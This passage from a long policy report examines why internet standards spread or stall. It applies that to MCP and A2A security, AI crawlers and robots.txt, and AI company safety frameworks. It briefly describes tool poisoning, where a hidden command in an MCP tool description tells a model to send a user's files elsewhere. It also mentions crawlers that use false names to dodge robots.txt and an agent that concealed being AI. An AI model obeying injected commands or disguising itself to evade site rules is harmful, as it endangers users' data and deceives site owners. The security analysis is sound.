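| What happens to those who stay out | Nothing until 2017, then warnings | Since 2024, penalties for bulk senders; none for staying at p=none | Nothing until August 2026, then penalties for generators; from 2027, for large platforms in California |
| Is failure visible? | Yes, the visitor sees a warning | To owners who read their reports, but seldom to recipients | No, an unlabelled picture looks ordinary |
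| Time to reach products | None, since Netscape launched it in its own browser | None for DMARC, which Yahoo enforced a year before the IETF published it | About three years from the first specification (2022) to a phone that signs every photo |
| Time to reach half of its users | About 20 years | Not reached after 12 years; 46% of the top million domains have a record | Not reached; 0.22% of images in a crawl of news sites had a manifest |
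| Time to protect by default | About 30 years, with Chrome's new prompt | Not reached; 21.5% of the top million domains enforce | Not reached; platforms labelled 14–67% of test posts |

HTTPS had the best starting position, because a site could protect its visitors without waiting for anyone else. It still took two decades to reach half of page loads, because for most sites that gain was too small to justify adopting it.

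Visible failures also helped adoption. When an online shop's certificate expires, it hears from customers the same day. But users don't report a missing label if they don't know it should be there, so a platform may learn of the problem only from an auditor.

### Five predictions

The history of the three standards suggests five predictions about others.

1. Adoption stops at the level the gatekeeper checks. Google accepts p=none, and most new DMARC records start there. The prediction is wrong if most parties that adopt under a requirement soon go well beyond it.
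2. A standard spreads fast where a lone adopter gains more than it pays, and slowly elsewhere. A group that adopts quickly without such a gain would count against this, and so would a group that has the gain and stays out.
3. The link whose operator gains least is the last one still failing. With Content Credentials, that link is the platform's label. A fair test requires someone to judge who gains least before looking at which link failed.
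4. Gatekeepers penalise those who stay out only after adoption is already high or costs have fallen. Chrome began to mark every HTTP page "Not secure" in 2018, when certificates were free and most page loads were already secure. An earlier penalty would have annoyed Chrome's own users. A single gatekeeper that imposed a penalty while adoption was rare and expensive would refute the prediction.
5. Where nobody outside measures the result, companies report nominal compliance as success. If the first independent audit finds about as much protection as the companies had reported, the prediction is wrong.

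The prediction about penalties applies only to gatekeepers. It would already have failed for governments, because the US government ordered its agencies to reject forged mail while most of their domains still had no DMARC record.

Four other standards can test these predictions: DNSSEC, the routing system RPKI, IPv6 and the browser signal Do Not Track.

### DNSSEC

Few domain owners use DNSSEC to sign their records against forgery, and an owner who does gains almost nothing unless others adopt it too. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts the worldwide rate of signature checking at 36% in 2025 and the rate of secure delegation at 7%. A domain has secure delegation when the registry above it, such as the one for .com, publishes a fingerprint of the domain's key. Without the fingerprint, nobody can trace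 the signatures to a trusted source.

The registries for the Netherlands (.nl) and Sweden (.se) changed the incentive by giving registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a discount of a few per cent on signed domains. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) reports that in July 2017, 52% of .nl domains and 51% of .se domains were signed, against 0.8% of .com domains. The discount was worth the trouble only to companies with very many domains. Large operators had signed 63% of their .nl domains, and small operators 8.5%. Under .com, which had no discount, both groups had signed about 1%. This strongly supports the prediction about lone gains, because large and small operators differed sharply only where the discount applied.

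The discount also shows adoption stopping at the level someone checks. US government guidelines recommend regularly replacing the keys that sign a domain's records, but operators could earn the discount without doing this. Large operators followed the guidelines on only 8% of their signed .nl domains, compared with 39% for small operators, which had little to gain from the discount. Many large operators had also signed domains under .com, .net and .org, where nobody paid them to. About half of those domains lacked secure delegation, so the signatures were useless.

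In SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, the Dutch registry's chief executive calls the discount "a great success". It was a success measured by the number of signed domains, and a domain with an old key still has some protection. But that number doesn't show the neglected keys, which researchers found by examining the records every day.

Dutch internet providers adopted DNSSEC more slowly than the registrars. They had to check the signatures, got no discount, and risked complaints whenever a faulty signature made a website unreachable. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) reported that only one in five Dutch access providers supported DNSSEC. The largest providers still resisted, although checking by then caused only 30 errors per million lookups, according to The Register's *Dutch name authority* (2018). KPN later turned on checking for all its customers,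 which SIDN says covered 30–40% of Dutch internet users.

Worldwide, the order is reversed, with checking well ahead of signing. Neither domain owners nor internet providers gain much from DNSSEC, so the prediction about the least-rewarded link doesn't clearly favor either order, and anyone could make it fit either one afterwards. The complete chain works even less often. According to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), only 0.54% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were validated from end to end.

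### Routing security

Under BGP, the protocol for exchanging routes, a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and traffic then goes to the wrong place. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorisation that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict an authorisation, a practice called route origin validation.

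Many more networks publish route authorisations than check them. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes had a valid authorisation, but route origin validation protected only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Another count, in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), put authorisation coverage at 67.4% in June.

The incentives suggest that networks would publish authorisations before they reject invalid routes. Publishing an authorisation carries little risk and protects the publisher's own addresses. When a network rejects invalid routes, much of the benefit goes to other address holders, and the network may cut its own customers off from legitimate sites. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) points out that many invalid routes come from faulty authorisations or ordinary operational practices. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes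 how one faulty authorisation took North Korea's small internet offline. It also finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because several major networks reject them. Protection is therefore better than the 26.6% suggests.

China clearly contradicts the prediction that organisations will adopt a standard when they can benefit from it alone. Once major networks rejected invalid routes, a Chinese provider could protect its addresses by publishing an authorisation, without waiting for anyone else. Few did, and in April 2026 authorisations covered only 4% of the country's routes. By July they covered 81%, because the national registry, CNNIC, had published them for the main providers, much as hosting companies had set up HTTPS for many websites. A single signed file grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Nothing suggests that the providers' incentives changed in those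 months.

The RPKI case doesn't really test the prediction about late penalties. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that authorisations first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that the global carrier Sparkle began to reject invalid routes in February 2026. Sparkle's decision penalises networks that publish wrong information but doesn't affect those that publish nothing, because validation lets through routes that have no authorisation.

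### IPv6

On 28 March 2026, 50.1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, the first majority since Google's records began in 2008. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives an average of 43% across several sources. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports 42%, after weighting each country by its number of internet users. Bush (2026) objects in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* that IPv6 carries only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. Google's figure and the exchange's can both be right, because Google's is a share of users rather than of data.

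The prediction about gains from adopting alone explains part of this pattern. A new mobile operator can save money by building its network around IPv6, whatever others do. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio in India, where IPv6 use has reached 72%. Older companies had already paid for working IPv4 networks and preferred to get their money's worth from them. But France and Spain both have long-established providers, and IPv6 use is 73% in France and 10% in Spain, so something else must explain that gap.

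No link stands out as the last to fail. Some well-known services still lack IPv6, but content networks such as Cloudflare can provide it for sites whose own servers don't support it.

Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers $0.005 an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address, according to Tom's Hardware. This penalty for using IPv4 came late, as predicted, when a large minority of Google's users already had IPv6. But this is only weak evidence for the prediction, because IPv4 addresses had become scarce and Amazon may simply have wanted to charge for them.

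### Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track turned on adds a short message to each request, asking the site not to track the user. Every major browser adopted the signal after it was proposed in 2009 (*SoK*, 2025), but it never had legal force. W3C ended the project in January 2019 because of insufficient deployment, according to the final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019). Apple and Mozilla later removed the setting from their browsers.

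Browser makers lost little by offering the setting, but websites and advertisers could lose income by obeying it. As one would expect from those incentives, the standard failed because websites didn't obey it.

Turning on Do Not Track by default did not help. Microsoft did so in Internet Explorer 10, although the specification required the user to make a deliberate choice. According to PPC Land, Fielding responded by changing Apache, a common web server, to ignore the signal from that browser. The change lasted only a month, but it shows that a browser default still depends on the site's cooperation. HTTPS doesn't have this limit, because it protects visitors as soon as a hosting company turns it on.

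California required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*). *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) examined the privacy policies of companies subject to the state's newer privacy law. Only 2.1% of the policies said the site honoured Do Not Track, 33.5% said it did not, and the rest did not specify. The prediction that companies report nominal compliance as success fails here, because hardly any company claimed to comply.

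Global Privacy Control (GPC), the successor to Do Not Track, sends a similar message, but companies covered by California's law must treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. The retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case partly about its failure to honour GPC. Dawoud and colleagues found that, on 915 sites that set cookies, GPC reduced the number of targeting cookies, which advertisers use to follow people, by 56%, compared with 38% for Do Not Track.

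The 38% is surprisingly high for a signal without legal force, and some of it may have another cause. In the same tests, the total number of cookies fell by 37% with Do Not Track on and by 33% with cookies from other domains blocked, although those cookies made up only about 4% of the total. Sites may have set fewer cookies on those visits for reasons unrelated to either setting. The difference between GPC and Do Not Track is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that the legal duty had an effect.

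The duty also produced doubtful claims. Dawoud and colleagues had cookie data for 151 covered sites that claimed to honour GPC. On 43 of them, or 28%, the signal did not reduce targeting cookies. The researchers report 39% because they leave out sites that set no targeting cookies in one of the two tests, including any that stopped setting them when they received the signal. A cookie does not prove that a company sold anyone's data, so these sites may not have broken the law. Still, *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) found that advertising cookies continued to appear after Californians opted out, and that most advertisers either did not read the industry's opt-out signals or read them inconsistently. According to PPC Land, investigators counted 118 advertising cookies at the health publisher Healthline after opting out in three different ways.

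### What the tests support

| Prediction | DNSSEC | RPKI | IPv6 | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption stops at the level checked | Held, where registries paid discounts | No test | No test | No test |
| Fast where a lone adopter gains, slow elsewhere | Held | Failed in China | Mixed | Held |
| The link whose operator gains least is the last still failing | Held in the Netherlands, unclear worldwide | Held | Unclear | Held |
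| Gatekeepers' penalties come late | No penalty so far | No penalty so far | Held, weakly | No penalty |
| Nominal compliance passes for success | Held in part | No test, since outsiders measure it regularly | No test, for the same reason | Failed, but held for GPC |

The predictions about incentives have the best evidence. The two about gatekeepers have had little testing because none of these four standards has a gatekeeper as powerful as Chrome or Gmail. Even the DNSSEC result comes from registries that paid for signatures, not from a relying party that refused unsigned domains.

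Among the failures, China's routes show that individual gains matter much less when one organisation can act for everyone. Do Not Track shows that companies have little reason to exaggerate their compliance until someone demands that they comply. The fifth prediction would be better if it applied only to standards that a law, a customer or a public promise obliges a company to meet.

### Cases chosen with hindsight

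Three cases are weak evidence when the person choosing them already knows the outcomes. The comparison of HTTPS, email authentication and Content Credentials has nine rows and only three columns, so several rows match the outcomes and any of them might be the cause. The four additional standards add less evidence than they seem to, because their histories were also public. A sympathetic judge can also interpret a phrase like "gains least" to fit whichever link failed.

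Comparisons within a single standard are more convincing, because much else stays the same. Large and small operators signed very different shares of their .nl domains but similar shares under .com. GPC and Do Not Track reached the same websites but had different effects. US agencies moved from p=none to p=reject when their deadline required it. These are not controlled experiments, but each rules out many of the explanations that a comparison between HTTPS and Content Credentials leaves open.

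Future events offer a better test. If organizations adopt standards only as far as someone checks, most platforms will meet the California rule that takes effect in January with a panel that users must tap to open, unless the state requires a label on the picture itself.

DNSSEC offers another. Several national registries already let a domain's technical operator set up secure delegation automatically, much as Let's Encrypt automated certificates. The .com registry, with 159.4 million domains, needs approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, before it can do the same. Automation would reduce the work of setting up DNSSEC but give the domain's owner no new benefit. If the prediction about lone gains is right, the share of .com domains that are signed will stay far below the 50% that the Dutch and Swedish registries reached with discounts. It could still rise quickly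 if a few large registrars sign all their customers' domains, as the Chinese registry did for routes.

### Young standards and poor ones

Nobody can yet say that Content Credentials have failed. They are less than five years old, and Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. HTTPS spread no faster, and at a similar age, around 2000, it protected mainly payment and login pages.

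But time alone did little to spread HTTPS. Its use climbed steeply once costs fell and browsers penalised sites without it. DNSSEC, which is roughly as old according to Qrator Labs, has had no comparable change in most of the world. For Content Credentials, the laws of 2026 and 2027 are the first large change in what platforms stand to lose, so the next two years will be more informative about adoption than the last five.

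Some standards stall because they are badly designed. The vague specification of the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), an early way to use the web on mobile phones, made it hard for products to work together. WAP also came with patent royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee, so its failure can't be blamed on the design alone. In other cases the better design lost. Thaler and Aboba compare RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols for checking who may use a network. TACACS+ was technically better in most respects, but RADIUS won because its specification and code were openly available early.

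A standard's design often matters because it affects how much work adopters must do and what they gain. IPv6 cannot communicate directly with IPv4, so a company that adopted it early still had to keep its old network running. DNSSEC takes more work to adopt because its set-up process has many manual steps. Poor design and a lack of incentives for adopters can therefore describe the same problem.

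Do Not Track's problem was more basic, because its specification did not define what a website had to do when it received the signal. Even a willing company could not know whether it complied. GPC kept the simple message, and California's law defined how websites had to respond.

Low adoption is therefore not enough reason to make a standard compulsory. ARC, an email standard that providers tried for years, failed largely because it required them to trust strangers, and a mandate would not have fixed that. Before a government or gatekeeper mandates a standard, someone has to show that it would work if everyone adopted it. Golaszewski and colleagues have given good reasons to doubt that Content Credentials could prove a photo is real, even if everyone adopted them.

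## Standards that let AI systems work together

About a year after Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all use it, although no law or gatekeeper required their makers to adopt it. Safeguards for these connections have spread much less evenly. In one survey of public MCP servers, two in five let anyone on the internet use their tools without logging in.

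### One request through MCP

A language model cannot read a calendar by itself, so the application around it has to fetch the information. Every new data source used to need its own custom connection, according to *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024). Connecting five AI applications to 20 services could take 100 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 25 programs.

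Suppose Mara asks an AI assistant whether she is free on Thursday, and her calendar service runs an MCP server:

1. The assistant's client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The client gives the model these descriptions along with Mara's question.
3. The model picks the tool that searches for events and fills in Thursday's date.
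4. The client sends the server a request with the tool's name, the date and the version of MCP it uses.
5. The server searches the calendar and returns the result, and the model writes an answer from it.

Because the calendar is private, the server should refuse these requests until Mara logs in, and direct the client to a login service. The client opens the login page in her browser, and she approves the connection. The client then receives a token, a temporary pass that works only for this server, and repeats the request with the token attached. This method is called OAuth, and many websites already use it to let people connect one account to another.

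Until July 2026, the client and server also had to set up a session before the first request. This caused trouble for large services because later requests had to reach the machine that stored the session, or the company had to share the session data among all its machines (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). In the new version, each request carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it.

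### One request through A2A

An MCP tool carries out a model's request. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) instead connects one agent to another, which chooses how to do the task. Each agent publishes an agent card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a list of what the agent can do and how to reach it.

Suppose Mara's assistant needs to book a hotel. It reads the card of the hotel's agent, finds that the agent takes bookings, and sends it a task with the dates and a price limit. The hotel's agent looks for a room, perhaps using MCP to query the hotel's own database, and returns an offer. The two companies can use different models and software, and neither has to write a special connection for the other.

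Each protocol began inside a single company and then moved to a neutral owner. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June 2025, less than three months after announcing it (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, and MCP was one of its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A's backers announced in August 2026 that A2A would join MCP there (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

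Neutral ownership of a standard reassures competitors that Anthropic or Google can't change the rules to suit itself. But neutral ownership can't explain MCP's early success, because the major AI products already supported MCP when Anthropic gave it away.

### What a lone adopter gains

One of the five predictions was that a standard spreads fast when adopting it is worth the effort even for a lone adopter. MCP is a good example. A developer who wants an assistant to read a company database has to write a connector anyway. Writing it as an MCP server takes little extra effort, and the server works the same day with a single client and may later work with others. SSH spread for a similar reason.

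A2A offers less to a lone adopter, because an agent card is useless until somebody else's agent reads it. A company with many agents could still start by connecting its own.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier figure | More than 90 million downloads of its developer kits in November 2025 | More than 100 supporting companies in June 2025 |
| Latest figure | More than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026 | More than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026 |
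| What the figure counts | Copies of code that developers fetch | Organisations that declare support |

The MCP figures come from *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Downloads are weak evidence of use because many companies' systems fetch a fresh copy each time they test their software, so one busy project can account for thousands. The later A2A figure, from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), counts declared support, a still earlier stage of adoption. The announcement also mentions production use in several industries, but a company can declare support before any of its agents has completed a task for another company's agent.

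There is better evidence that people build with MCP. In June 2026, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot searched GitHub, where developers share code, for *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). After they removed empty and inactive projects and most small experiments, 33,319 projects remained. Of these, 93.7% used MCP for tasks such as reading email or trading, and the rest studied, tested, extended or secured the protocol itself.

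Rivals of the company that created MCP adopted it early, which supports the prediction. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's announcement of its move to the Linux Foundation, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products with full client support. But demand for AI agents was growing rapidly in the same months, and a less convenient protocol from a leading AI company might also have done well. The outcome was also already known when the prediction was applied to it. A comparison within MCP is more useful, because the same companies, during the same boom, had to decide both whether to connect and whether to make the connection safe.

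### How many servers ask for a login

A developer can leave out MCP's login step without noticing, because the connection still works and the tools may even be easier to use. Mistakes in the format of a message are noticed at once because they make the connection fail.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) permits this. It states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL" and that web-based servers offering it "SHOULD" follow the OAuth rules, which leaves room for exceptions. The strict requirements apply only once an operator has chosen to use OAuth, although some research papers describe it as mandatory for remote servers.

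Five counts from 2026 differ widely on how many operators do. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used security search engines to find servers on the open internet and then contacted each one. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources and tested how live servers behaved. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the newest figure. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled two registries, public directories of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of servers in the official registry.

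| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.6% had no authentication; 69.6% had no OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | 53% had no authentication |
| Sohail | 76 reachable remote servers | 9% listed their tools without a login |
| Kraishan | Code for 14,353 servers | About 7% appeared open to the network without authentication |

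Padilla's figure looks the worst partly because it counts only one kind of login. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of servers restricted access with a fixed key or token instead of OAuth. Kraishan's figure is low partly because many registry entries are programs that run on the user's own computer, where outsiders can't reach them. This figure is also an estimate. The scanner flagged 9.6% of servers, and a hand check of 42 such findings confirmed 30.

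The figures from Zhou and colleagues and from Aleinikov are the most comparable, and they suggest that about half of the remote servers an outsider can find are open. The two figures come from different lists of servers, so the rise from 40.6% to 53% doesn't show that security got worse.

Some servers can reasonably be left open. One that gives out public train times, for example, doesn't need to check who is connecting. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments. But one open server in Zhou and colleagues' sample, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

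Servers that do ask for a login often do it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account or read private information. The researchers could test only servers that let new applications register automatically, and that feature was the most common source of flaws, so the 119 are not a fair sample of all 2,428 OAuth servers. Still, a count of servers with OAuth can include many that comply with the standard in name only.

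The difference between connection and security is therefore what one would expect from the incentives. One complication is that the company with the exposed customer records had plenty to lose but had no sign that anything was wrong.

### What registries and clients check

A registry could refuse to list unsafe servers. The official registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan found that anyone could publish there with little vetting. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. Some listings pointed to expired domains, which a stranger could buy and use to answer requests meant for the original server.

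A server that was safe at first can change later. Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had kept their name but moved to a different host. Most may only have changed hosting company, but a user's application receives no notice either way. The registry also keeps no record of the tool descriptions, which the model reads. A dishonest operator can hide a command in a description, for example to send the user's files elsewhere, which researchers call tool poisoning. The operator could add the command months after users had come to trust the server, and the registry entry would stay the same.

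Automatic scanning can't yet fill the gap. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a result the study itself describes as unreliable. A registry that removed every server those scanners flagged would have almost nothing left. Schipper's scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

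The newest checks concern the login. Suppose Mara's client uses two login services, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker may be able to get the client to send them a code issued by the other service. Since July 2026 the specification has required clients to compare the service named in the reply with the one they contacted (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Many login services don't yet put their names in their replies, so a client that rejected every unnamed reply would break ordinary logins. The specification lets a service announce that it always includes its name. Clients must then reject any unnamed reply from that service, but they accept unnamed replies from services that haven't announced this. Ozment and Schechter proposed a similar approach for email in 2006.

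Anthropic began adding the July version of MCP to its own products on the day it was released, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The new version makes logins safer where they exist, but it doesn't make a client refuse a server that has no login or detect a poisoned description.

### Showing which agent is calling

A login service must also identify the application requesting access. With automatic registration, any program can register itself and choose the name the user sees. The July specification keeps this method only for compatibility. Its preferred method, from an IETF draft, identifies the application by a web address, from which the login service fetches a description of the application. An attacker who copies the name of Mara's assistant still can't publish a page on its maker's domain.

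Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let the reader check who issued a card. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. This work can help establish whose software is calling. It is much harder to show that an agent is following its user's wishes rather than a command it read on a web page.

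Some developers also don't want websites to recognise their agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a dispute between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts. The developer had chosen not to identify the agent as AI. The retailer won a preliminary injunction, but a US federal appeals court vacated it in August 2026. Developers have a good reason not to label their agents if they expect websites to block labelled ones.

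### When obeying costs the adopter

The oldest standard for telling automated visitors what they may do has the same problem. A website can publish a file named robots.txt with lines such as these:

`User-agent: GPTBot`
`Disallow: /`

A website can use a robots.txt file to ask GPTBot, a crawler that visits and copies web pages to collect training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. If the crawler complies, the website benefits and the crawler's operator loses the content. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, which is why *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes the standard as relying on good faith.

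Website owners have a growing reason to use it. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and in 15% where it didn't. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but a publisher could reasonably fear that AI companies would use its pages and send fewer readers in return.

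Restrictions are most common on sites whose content is most valuable for training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit by Longpre and co-authors that found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training collections, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of the domains. In another study, 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely. Some of these restrictions come from a setting in the owner's website-building service or from a ready-made file, so not all of them reflect a careful decision about AI.

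The large AI companies obey robots.txt more often than their incentives suggest. One study found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, followed it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some bots used a false name. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports a third, by Kim and co-authors, which found that crawlers obeyed stricter instructions less often. One would expect this if operators consider what they lose by complying, since they lose little by slowing down but lose all the content under a complete ban.

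So the prediction about lone adopters holds only in part. A well-known company that sends a crawler under its own name risks lawsuits and bad publicity if it ignores the file, and these risks can outweigh the value of the pages. An operator that hides its crawler's identity avoids both. Studies that sort visits by the name a crawler gives will therefore tend to overstate compliance.

The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to give websites a more precise vocabulary for stating their preferences. Robots.txt controls whether a crawler may fetch a page, but an owner may want to allow search engines and refuse AI training. A clearer request would remove one excuse for ignoring it, but would not change who bears the burden of complying. TDMRep, an earlier format for reserving rights over text and data mining, shows how little a better vocabulary can achieve by itself. One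 study cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* found the file on only 45 hosts.

Hosting networks can do more than ask bots to stay away, because they can refuse to deliver the page. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now blocks bots that it classifies as agents from pages with adverts on new domains. It does this by default, so the site's owner doesn't have to act. There is still no evidence on how many unwanted visits this stops, and the network has to recognise the bot first. Blocking can also hurt the website. According to the network company Cloudflare, as cited in *terms.txt*, a small site must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find.

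### Could a few large clients impose security on MCP?

Most people reach MCP servers through a small number of products, and the makers of those products could require security much as browser makers did. A server that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all blocked would lose most of its users. These companies can also move quickly. On the day the July specification came out, the four main developer kits supported it, even though it broke compatibility with older software, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft endorsed it.

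Sohail's comparison of hosts is the best evidence that someone other than a server's developer can raise its security. The hosting platform Smithery handles logins for all the servers it runs. None of the 56 Smithery servers Sohail could reach allowed access without a login, while 7 of the 20 hosted elsewhere did. The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery. The dates also conflict, because Sohail places the measurements in June 2025, three months before the official registry that supplied the other 20 servers opened in preview. Still, the pattern matches that of HTTPS, whose use was also closely tied to a site's host.

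There is no sign so far that any large client refuses MCP servers without a login. Client makers would have less reason to do so than Google had with Chrome. A browser's warnings about unencrypted pages protect the person using it, whereas an MCP server that exposes customer records harms the customers of the company that runs the server, and the person using the AI assistant may notice nothing. A client that refused servers without a login would also offer its users fewer tools than its competitors.

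Moved servers and poisoned descriptions are different because they threaten the client's own users, and the client is well placed to catch them. Sohail's scanner could not inspect 63 of the 76 reachable servers because they required a login, but a client that logs in for its user sees every tool description. The client could store a copy and, if the description or the host changed, ask the user before continuing.

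The prediction about late penalties implies that AI companies will wait before their clients refuse remote servers that don't require a login, as Chrome's makers waited before penalizing HTTP pages. The prediction will be wrong if a large client starts refusing these servers while about half of all remote servers still don't require a login. Clients could start warning users about changed tools much sooner, since the warnings would interrupt only people using servers that had changed.

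## AI company safety frameworks: what was promised and what was kept

An AI company writes its own safety framework, judges whether its models have crossed the framework's thresholds, and can revise it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise, first made in 2023, not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and its products kept working as before.

### From a threshold to a decision

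Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a typical framework, its staff go through five steps:

1. They start from a capability threshold that the company has already defined. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
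2. They test the model to see how close it comes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower "alert threshold", so that the company gets a warning before a later version reaches the dangerous level.
3. They add safeguards if the model is too close. Some block dangerous requests. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who has the weights can remove the blocks.
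4. They assess the risk that remains. For the most dangerous capabilities, Google requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable.
5. Executives decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, because a more determined user may find a better way to draw it out. OpenAI allowed for this in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of tests on a forthcoming model named Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It told the public the next day. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the two levels in OpenAI's framework. A model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development.

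The hardest threshold to measure concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly one of the reasons. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of the models grows ninefold, so doubling the pace would require 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

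This threshold depends on how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 9 November, in the safety document for its newest released model, the company wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and points out that they can both be true. Two browsers that check the same expired certificate will get the same result, but two experts with the same evidence could still disagree about whether this threshold has been met.

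### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Report if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

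Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A board committee oversees them. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document about its legal duties but still calls this framework the foundation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the 2025 rewrite, judged the new structure more sensible than the old one. It also said that OpenAI had committed itself to little because it had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

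Google writes that "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't name a person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, calls the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
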